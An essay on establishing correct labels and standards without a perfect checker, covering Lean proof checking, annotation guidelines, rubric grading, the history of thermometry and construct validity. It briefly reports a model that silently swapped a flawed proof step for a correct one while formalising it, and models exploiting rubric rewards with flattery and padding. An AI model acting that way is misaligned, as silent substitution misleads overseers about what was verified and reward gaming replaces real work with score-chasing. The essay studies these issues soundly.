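For a mathematics problem, the question and the rules of mathematics determine the answer, and a reviewer who finds an error can show it to others. This fails when the question doesn't say what its writer meant. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that the benchmark's first public example made no sense as stated. The problem's author agreed that one formula was nonsense but thought it too strong to say this of the whole problem, and Epoch corrected it. To find the right answer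 to such a question, a reviewer has to find out what the author meant rather than work through it more carefully, and the author is much better placed to explain that than an ideal mathematician who had never met him.

### A proof that passes

A proof can be checked without a stored answer. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, people write a theorem and its proof as code, and Lean accepts the proof only if every step follows. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a benchmark of 68 problems that were open in August 2026, each translated into Lean. An AI system has to prove or disprove each statement, and Lean can check its proof without human raters, even if no person has ever found the answer.

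When Lean accepts a proof, somebody still has to decide what the proof is evidence for. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra a true theorem with a bad proof and asked it to write the argument in Lean. The theorem says that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorises the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong, because at x = 0 this gives −1 and the original gives 1. The model returned a proof that Lean accepted, but it had replaced the factorisation with the correct one, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without saying so. Lean's check therefore supports the correct label "this theorem is true", but not the label "this written proof is valid", which is incorrect.

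Bastounis and colleagues found the same kind of mismatch in OpenAI's announced solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. At one point the written paper bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest result in the Lean code needs five and so is weaker. They say the Lean code doesn't show that the written proof is right, but they don't claim the proof is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, and that OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs.

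Lean also can't check whether the formal statement means what people meant by the original question, which is a judgement about language. Epoch AI allows for errors at this stage on another set of open problems. According to its *About FrontierMath* (2026), Epoch records when an automatic verifier accepts a solution but adds it to the headline total only after a mathematician confirms it.

### Guidelines that prescribe and guidelines that invite

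A team can define "hateful" in writing, even though no program can check whether a post is hateful the way Lean checks a proof. The label "hateful" is then correct if and only if the post meets the written definition.

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, call this approach prescriptive and distinguish it from a descriptive one. Under prescriptive guidelines, raters apply one stated view, whatever they think themselves. A social media company needs labels like these to train a system that enforces its content policy. Under descriptive guidelines, raters give their own views, which suits a researcher studying how beliefs about hate speech differ. If a project doesn't choose between the two, its labels will neither reflect one view consistently nor record a range of views in a way anyone can interpret.

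Röttger and colleagues tested the difference by having 60 raters label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. One group of twenty answered "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" A second group used detailed guidelines to answer "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" A third group answered the same question as the second, but with only a short definition.

| Instructions | Agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
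|---|---|---|
| Own view | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Criteria with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Criteria with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Fleiss' kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce. It is low for the first group because its members used one label far more often than the other, so chance alone would have produced about 67% agreement. The third group did no better. Asking raters about "the criteria" evidently achieves little unless they know the criteria in detail. Without that knowledge, they seem to fall back on their own opinions.

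Under descriptive guidelines, a split vote may therefore reflect a real difference in beliefs, which the team wants to record, or a careless mistake. Under prescriptive guidelines, it means that somebody misapplied the rules or that the rules were inadequate, and the team should find out which. That is difficult if raters record only their labels. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) points out that raters usually don't record which guideline they relied on, and proposes that they do. If two raters cite the same rule and disagree, its wording may be unclear, and if neither can cite a rule, the guidelines have a gap.

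The kappa of 0.78 is evidence of reliability, not validity, since detailed guidelines for a bad definition of hate speech could have produced the same figure. Röttger and colleagues see an advantage in writing the definition down, since people can then at least challenge it. They also accept that no guidelines cover every case and that raters have to use their own judgement for the rest.

### Grading with rubrics

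Developers increasingly grade long replies with a rubric, a list of criteria that are each worth a set number of points. The best-known example is *HealthBench*, which Arora and colleagues published at OpenAI in 2025. It contains 5,000 conversations about health, and 262 physicians wrote 48,562 different criteria for judging a chatbot's next reply. A criterion might be that the reply tells the user to call an ambulance. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, with negative points for things a reply should not do. GPT-4.1, a language model, marks each criterion as met or not met, and the score is the reply's total points divided by the highest total possible.

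Splitting the question up in this way makes each part easier to judge but doesn't remove disagreement. Arora and colleagues compared GPT-4.1's decisions with physicians' on 34 widely used criteria. GPT-4.1 had a macro F1 score of 0.71, on a measure that gives equal weight to "met" and "not met" and equals 1 for a perfect match. In five of the seven themes, it scored higher than the average physician did when compared with other physicians. So the automated grader is about as good as a physician at predicting physicians' decisions, but physicians differ over whether a reply meets a criterion that they can all read. The comparison also covers only a tiny part of the rubric, which has nearly ten different criteria for every conversation.

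Developers also train models on rubric scores, as Gunjal and colleagues did in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), and models learn to exploit these scores. In *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (2025), Huang and colleagues had to add a rubric that penalises replies for opening with compliments to the user or praising their own quality. If a rubric mainly gives points for including things, a reply that includes everything will score well even if nobody would want to read it.

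Experts who grade proofs also have to consider more than truth. Lauren Williams, who helped grade AI systems' answers to research questions, told Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences that a few answers were correct and novel, while others were correct but strange or clunky. The graders had a separate category for answers that needed minor revisions because of mathematical errors or poor citations.

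### Three lines for a condolence letter

Suppose a team writes this rubric for the two drafts:

- 5 points if the message offers sympathy for the death of the colleague's father
- 3 points if it offers a specific kind of practical help
- minus 4 points if it claims a closeness that the two colleagues don't have

The plain draft offers sympathy and help with work, so it scores the maximum of 8. The warm draft offers sympathy but no help, so it scores 5, or 1 if it also claims too much closeness. Under this rubric, "the plain draft is better" is correct, and a rater who says otherwise has made a demonstrable mistake. A letter that names the wrong parent is also easy to judge under the rubric.

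The third line needs judgement. One rater may read "I keep thinking of you" as a claim to be close friends, while another reads it as ordinary kindness. The team could list forbidden phrases, but it would soon find letters that were presumptuous without using any of them. The rubric also can't distinguish two letters that both score 8, even if one is graceful and the other reads like a form letter. Adding a line for "tactful wording" would make the score depend partly on each rater's taste again.

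The team's largest decision was which lines to include in the rubric. If the second line gave its 3 points for acknowledging the colleague's grief instead of for offering help, the plain draft would score 5 and the warm one would score 8, as long as it didn't claim too much closeness. Raters could apply either rubric without error, so the team determined which draft would win when it wrote the rubric.

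### Can the rubric be wrong?

A rubric for health advice is wrong if it gives points for a treatment that harms patients, no matter how many physicians approved the rubric. Similarly, a rubric for the interest question is wrong if it gives points for £1,500. A criterion can also fail to express what its writer meant, like the garbled formula in FrontierMath.

The condolence rubric could be wrong in a less obvious way. If the team wrote it to find letters that comfort bereaved people, they were predicting that the letters it rewards would do so, and they can test this by asking people how such letters affected them. Suppose most of them say that offers of help with work felt like a hint that they were falling behind. The rubric's second line is then a mistake, even though every label based on it was correct under the rule. The team can discover this without an ideal judge or a rubric for assessing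 rubrics, because whether a letter comforts people doesn't depend on what the rubric rewards.

If the team only wanted to have some rule, its rubric can't be incorrect. People might dislike it, as they might dislike the offside rule in football, and the team might change it. But "better" would mean only "higher-scoring under these three lines", and the team should say so when it reports that its chatbot writes better letters.

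## Setting a standard when no standard exists yet

A rubric for comforting letters can be wrong about what comforts people, but a team can't discover this without a way to measure comfort, and no established one exists. If the team invents a measure, the team seems to need a better one to check it against. Physicists had the same difficulty with temperature. They had no correct thermometer to copy, but they still built thermometers far more accurate than their first ones.

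### A thermometer to check the thermometer

A liquid thermometer works because the liquid expands as it gets hotter. Suppose you mark its level in melting ice as 0 and in boiling water as 100, and divide the distance into a hundred equal steps. The mark at 50 is right only if the liquid expands evenly. To check this, you would have to compare its volume with the true temperature at many points, which requires a thermometer you already trust.

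In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), Hasok Chang calls this the problem of nomic measurement, or measurement that relies on a law. NYU's lecture slides on the book, also titled *Inventing Temperature*, give the general form. We infer a quantity X that we can't observe from a quantity Y that we can, using a law X = f(Y), but we can't test the law without already knowing some values of X. In practice, the choice of liquid mattered. Mercury, alcohol and water thermometers all agreed at 0 and 100, but when the mercury thermometer read 50, the alcohol one read 44 and the water one read 26.

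Even the two end marks on a thermometer's scale had to be justified. In 1693 the astronomer Edmond Halley complained that each workman made thermometers to his own standard. The remedy was to use fixed points, which are events that always happen at the same temperature, but showing that water always boils at the same temperature seems to require a thermometer.

Chang answers that people could begin with a cruder standard, touch. They had reason to trust the thermoscope, a tube with no numbers on it, because its level usually rose when things felt hotter. A thermoscope can't show how much hotter one thing is than another, but it can show whether the level returns to the same place whenever water boils. Investigators found that it did so only roughly, and got steadier results by controlling the air pressure and using the steam instead of the water. The thermoscope could also correct touch.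 It shows one level for lukewarm water, even though the water feels cool to a hand that has been in hot water and warm to one that has been in cold water.

In 1772, the Genevan naturalist Jean-André De Luc tried to find out which liquid expanded most evenly. He mixed equal amounts of freezing and boiling water, which should give a temperature of 40 on a scale where water boils at 80. Mercury read 38.6, alcohol 33.7 and water 19.2, so he chose mercury. But his calculation assumed that warming water by one degree always takes the same amount of heat. John Dalton's theory of heat implied that the mixture was hotter than De Luc thought, and René-Just Haüy's implied that it was cooler. They could not settle the matter without a reliable thermometer.

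### Regnault's test

In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault tested thermometers without relying on a theory of heat. He reasoned that if a type of thermometer gives true temperatures, all thermometers of that type must at least agree with each other, a requirement he called comparability. Mercury thermometers failed because their readings depended on the kind of glass. When an air thermometer read 350°C, one mercury thermometer read 360.5°C and another, made with different glass, read 354°C. Two air thermometers containing air at different densities stayed within 0.3 degrees of each other up to about 340°C. Regnault decided to use only air thermometers for temperatures above 100°C.

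The test relies on what Chang calls the principle of single value, that a real physical property has no more than one value in a given situation. Chang thinks neither logic nor experience can prove this principle, but that we can't accept something as a real property if it violates the principle.

A type of thermometer can pass the comparability test and still be wrong. As NYU points out, Regnault did not establish that air expands evenly with temperature. A thermometer containing a different gas read almost three degrees lower than an air thermometer at about 320°C. If several thermometers of that kind had agreed with each other, investigators could not have used comparability to choose between the two gases. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* adds that investigators could always vary some further condition, so they had to judge when the agreement was good enough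 to work with.

Regnault even used a mercury thermometer inside his air thermometer, to find the temperature of the air in its connecting tubes. Chang defends this because the tubes held so little air that an error there had little effect, and because mercury was fairly reliable at moderate temperatures. Regnault's evidence was the agreement of the final readings, which did not require every part of the apparatus to be beyond criticism.

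### Correcting the starting point

Chang calls this kind of progress epistemic iteration. An episode of The HPS Podcast with Chang describes it as starting from an imperfect position and using the results of inquiry to correct it. People relied on touch to justify trusting thermoscopes, then used thermoscopes to correct touch and to help establish the fixed points for numerical thermometers. Later, William Thomson (Lord Kelvin) defined temperature using the theory of heat engines, and his experiments with James Joule showed how far air thermometers departed from that definition. The certification regress therefore need not end in a perfect checker, provided that people can use later standards to overrule earlier ones.

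The early investigators had no trusted thermometer, and they also did not fully know what temperature was. In *Scientific Representation* (2008), the philosopher Bas van Fraassen argues that we can't say what counts as a measurement of temperature without assuming something about what temperature is, or say what temperature is without assuming something about how to measure it. In his view, people settled both questions together as their theories and instruments developed. *Coordination and Measurement* explains that, for van Fraassen, a measurement locates its target within a theoretical space that people have already constructed. For example, a reading of 50 is halfway between 0 and 100 only if temperature has equal intervals. Similarly, a reward score presupposes that replies lie on a single line from worse to better, and the three raters whose preferences formed a cycle gave a reason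 to doubt this.

This does not make temperature a matter of opinion, because Regnault could choose which instrument to use but had no control over whether two of them gave the same readings.

### Testing a measure without a criterion

Psychologists who want to measure anxiety have no fixed reference point like the boiling point of water. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) proposed a way to validate a test when no available criterion is fully valid. Checking every criterion against a more ultimate one would lead, in a phrase they quote, to "infinite frustration". They instead judge a test by a nomological network, a set of claims that connect the construct (the attribute the test is meant to measure) to other constructs and to things people can observe.

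In an invented example, students' scores on an anxiety test have a correlation of 0.45 with ratings of their tenseness by people who know them. Patients with anxiety score highest on average, and "normal" people score lower. The scores have almost no correlation with social class or career aims, which makes it less likely that the test measures academic ambition. No single result is the standard, but together they support the interpretation that the test measures anxiety.

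Cronbach and Meehl use temperature to show how a measure can become more trustworthy than the criterion that first supported it. Their other example is Alfred Binet's intelligence scale, which psychologists first accepted because children's scores tended to agree with their teachers' judgements. By 1955, Cronbach and Meehl would trust a score of 135 over three teachers who called the child stupid. This example is less convincing because they support the thermometer with regular melting points, the behaviour of gases and a theory of why mercury expands, but offer no comparable support for the intelligence scale.

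When a prediction fails, the test may be faulty, the theory false, or the experiment poor, and researchers have to judge which is most likely. Revising the theory in effect redefines the construct, and Cronbach and Meehl require researchers to test the revision on fresh data because it may only fit the quirks of the first sample. Schimmack, in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, complains that few researchers follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice to quantify validity. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) finds that validity has received limited attention in AI evaluation.

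Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, divide construct validity into seven aspects. For the label "comforting", a team could ask:

| Aspect | Question about the labels |
|---|---|
| Face validity | Do they look plausible? |
| Content validity | Do they cover what matters about comfort, and nothing else? |
| Convergent validity | Do they agree with other, tested measures of comfort? |
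| Discriminant validity | Do they differ from measures of other things, such as length? |
| Predictive validity | Do they predict how recipients respond? |
| Hypothesis validity | Do they fit what researchers already know about grief? |
| Consequential validity | What happens when people use them? |

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, warn that machine-learning researchers often go straight from a vague idea to an instrument, such as a set of instructions for raters. They recommend writing an explicit definition that connects the concept to things people can observe before designing the instrument. In one of their examples, a team wants to count passages that demean social groups. Disabled people might point out that the team's definition leaves out calling them "inspirational". Better training for raters would not fix this, because raters who applied the definition correctly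 would still miss those passages.

### When rules and judgements correct each other

Philosophers use a similar method where there may be nothing to measure. Nelson Goodman argued in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) that we justify our rules of reasoning by changing a rule if it leads to a conclusion we are unwilling to accept, and rejecting a conclusion if it breaks a rule we are unwilling to change. He admitted that this looks circular but thought the circle was virtuous. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls applied the method to morality and called its goal reflective equilibrium. A person reaches it when her principles fit the particular judgements she makes calmly and with adequate information. Rawls later distinguished a narrow version from a wide one, in which she also considers rival moral theories and the arguments for them.

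Reflective equilibrium resembles construct validity in that any rule or judgement can be revised. But construct validity requires a nomological network that yields predictions about observable things, whereas someone could reach reflective equilibrium by adjusting only her own opinions.

### A loop for labels

A labelling team could combine these methods in a loop:

1. Draft a guideline.
2. Have raters apply it and give their reasons.
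3. Study their disagreements.
4. Revise the guideline, and any labels that no longer fit it.
5. Test the result on fresh items, using evidence that did not come from the raters or the guideline.

Suppose the first guideline for the interest example is to choose the more helpful answer. The raters' reasons show that two of them did the calculation and three found answer B clearer. The team revises the guideline to put accuracy first. Those three now do the calculation too, but they add £50 each year and still get £1,500.

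The team could then try something like Regnault's test. The three raters' method gives £1,500 after ten years if the user leaves the money alone, but £1,562.50 if she closes the account after five years and moves the whole balance (£1,250 by their method) into an identical one. The other two raters' method gives £1,628.89 either way. The mismatch does not refute £1,500, since a bank could offer an account that pays interest only on deposits. But it shows the three raters that they assumed interest earns no interest, which "compound" rules out. A statement from a real compound-interest account would contradict their figures from the second year onwards. The right answer was £1,629 from the start, and the loop has helped the team find it. The team then corrects the labels and adds a two-year check to the guideline.

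Suppose three raters prefer the warm condolence draft and two prefer the plain one. The first guideline is to choose the better letter, and the raters' reasons show that some judged comfort and others good manners. The team decides it wants to know which letter would comfort the recipient more. One rater had misread the drafts, and she switches to the plain one after rereading them. The majority now favours the plain draft, although nobody has shown that it is more comforting.

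To test the new label, the team asks people who have lost a parent to read similar pairs. Suppose those who were close to their parent mostly find the warm letters more comforting, and those who had fallen out with theirs mostly prefer the plain ones. The team can then split its question in two, as Cronbach and Meehl allow researchers to divide anxiety into types. Raters must now find out how close the colleague was to her father before they choose. If people in similar circumstances still differ, the principle of single value does not hold for how comforting a letter is in general. The team should then record how the recipients divide, or ask about one particular recipient.

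If the team keeps the original question of which letter is simply better, it can still bring its rules and judgements into equilibrium. But two teams could reach different equilibria if one started from the rule that a letter should ask little of its reader and the other from the rule that it should acknowledge her grief. Each could adjust its judgements to fit its own rule, just as two types of thermometer can each give consistent readings but disagree with each other.

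### Learning norms from fallible feedback

In *Learning Normativity* (2020), the AI researcher Abram Demski proposes that AI systems learn without treating any standard as final. He starts from the way children learn a language. Adults make mistakes when they speak, the grammatical rules they can state have exceptions, and they sometimes misjudge which sentences are correct. Nearly every child still learns correct usage, even though adults' speech, rules and judgements don't define it.

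One technique he considers, virtual evidence, treats a label as changing the odds of an answer instead of settling it. Suppose A and B start out equally likely, and each rater's vote doubles the odds of the answer she chose. Three votes for B and two for A make the odds two to one in favour of B. If somebody then does the calculation and gets A, and the system counts this as multiplying the odds of A by 1,000, the odds become 500 to one in favour of A.

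Demski also wants a system to be able to reinterpret feedback. It might learn that raters' votes mean little when one answer sounds much more confident than the other, and give less weight to all such votes, including those already collected. In his own example, it learns that a person's feedback gets worse just before lunch.

But a method of reinterpreting feedback could also be wrong, and so could a method of improving it. Demski therefore wants the system to learn at every level and to accept feedback on how it reaches its answers. His follow-up post, *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity*, argues that moving up a level doesn't solve the original problem, because an imperfect measure of success can do great harm there too. People can give explicit feedback at only a few levels, so the system has to apply what it learns at one level to the others.

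Demski's mathematical sketch uses quantilizers, which choose at random from the best few per cent of a set of fairly safe options instead of always taking the one with the highest score. A quantilizer needs a way to score options, a source of safe options and a percentage, and in the sketch other quantilizers select all three. He looks for a stable state, in which another round of selection would change nothing. He acknowledges that there are many stable states, including "crazy" ones, and that the sketch largely fails to make feedback reinterpretable. One reader doubted that people can give good feedback about abstract methods, because they often overlook considerations that would be obvious in a particular case.

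A team can adopt part of the idea without the mathematics. If it keeps each rater's original choice and reasons as well as the final label, it can reinterpret them when it finds a flaw in its guideline.

### A loop that settles on a mistake

The main objection to all these methods is that a loop can settle on a shared error. Suppose the three raters who prefer £1,500 persuade the other two, and the team revises its guideline to say that the account earns 5% of the original deposit each year. Agreement between pairs of raters rises from 40% to 100%, and a reward model learns to predict the labels almost perfectly, even though the labels are all wrong.

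In 1980, Stephen Stich and Richard Nisbett objected to Goodman's account that people's rules and judgements can fit each other and still be wrong. Many people think that after a run of reds at roulette, black is more likely. They might also accept this as a general rule, which would fit their judgements perfectly. Wide reflective equilibrium is a partial reply, because it requires them to consider the theory of probability. But a group that had never heard of the theory, or that rejected it, could keep making the mistake.

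Comparing measures with each other doesn't reveal a flaw they share. Jacobs and Wallach discuss COMPAS, a system that American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. It counts new arrests as new crimes, although police arrest some innocent people and never catch some guilty ones. COMPAS scores would probably agree with those of other systems that make the same assumption, which would give what Jacobs and Wallach call "a false sense of security".

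They also describe a case in which outside evidence revealed the mistake. Some American healthcare systems used predicted costs to identify the patients who most needed extra care. Black patients often cost less than white patients with the same needs, because they had less access to care. Only 18% of the patients one model selected were Black. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues compared patients with similar predicted costs and found that the Black patients were sicker. More data on costs would not have exposed this error, but data on health did, because a patient can be ill without anyone spending money on her.

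Outside evidence can be imperfect, but it should be unlikely to go wrong for the same reason as the labels. In the 1780s the potter Josiah Wedgwood estimated the temperature of kilns from how much pieces of clay shrank in them. His critics used other methods, such as timing the cooling of hot objects. Chang thinks each of their standards was as poorly established as Wedgwood's, and that their main strength was their agreement with each other. Methods this different were unlikely to share a mistake, as with the measurements of the speed of light that Peirce described.

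In the interest example, the bank statement is evidence of this kind. The team could also rewrite answer B in a hesitant tone without changing the figures. If raters then stopped preferring it, the team would learn that their labels depended on tone, even without knowing the right sum. This test would not expose raters who sincerely believed that simple interest applied, because they would keep choosing £1,500. A second team that started from a different guideline might expose them, unless its members had learned about interest from the same mistaken source.

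To judge whether two sources of evidence are independent, the team needs to know something about what causes their errors, and it may be wrong about that too. Chang's account allows for this, since later inquiry can correct the team's view of its sources as well as its labels. But this works only if evidence other than the team's own opinion can contradict the labels. For example, bereaved readers could disprove the team's claim that the warm draft is more comforting. If the team claims only that the draft is better, it must first say what observation would count against that.
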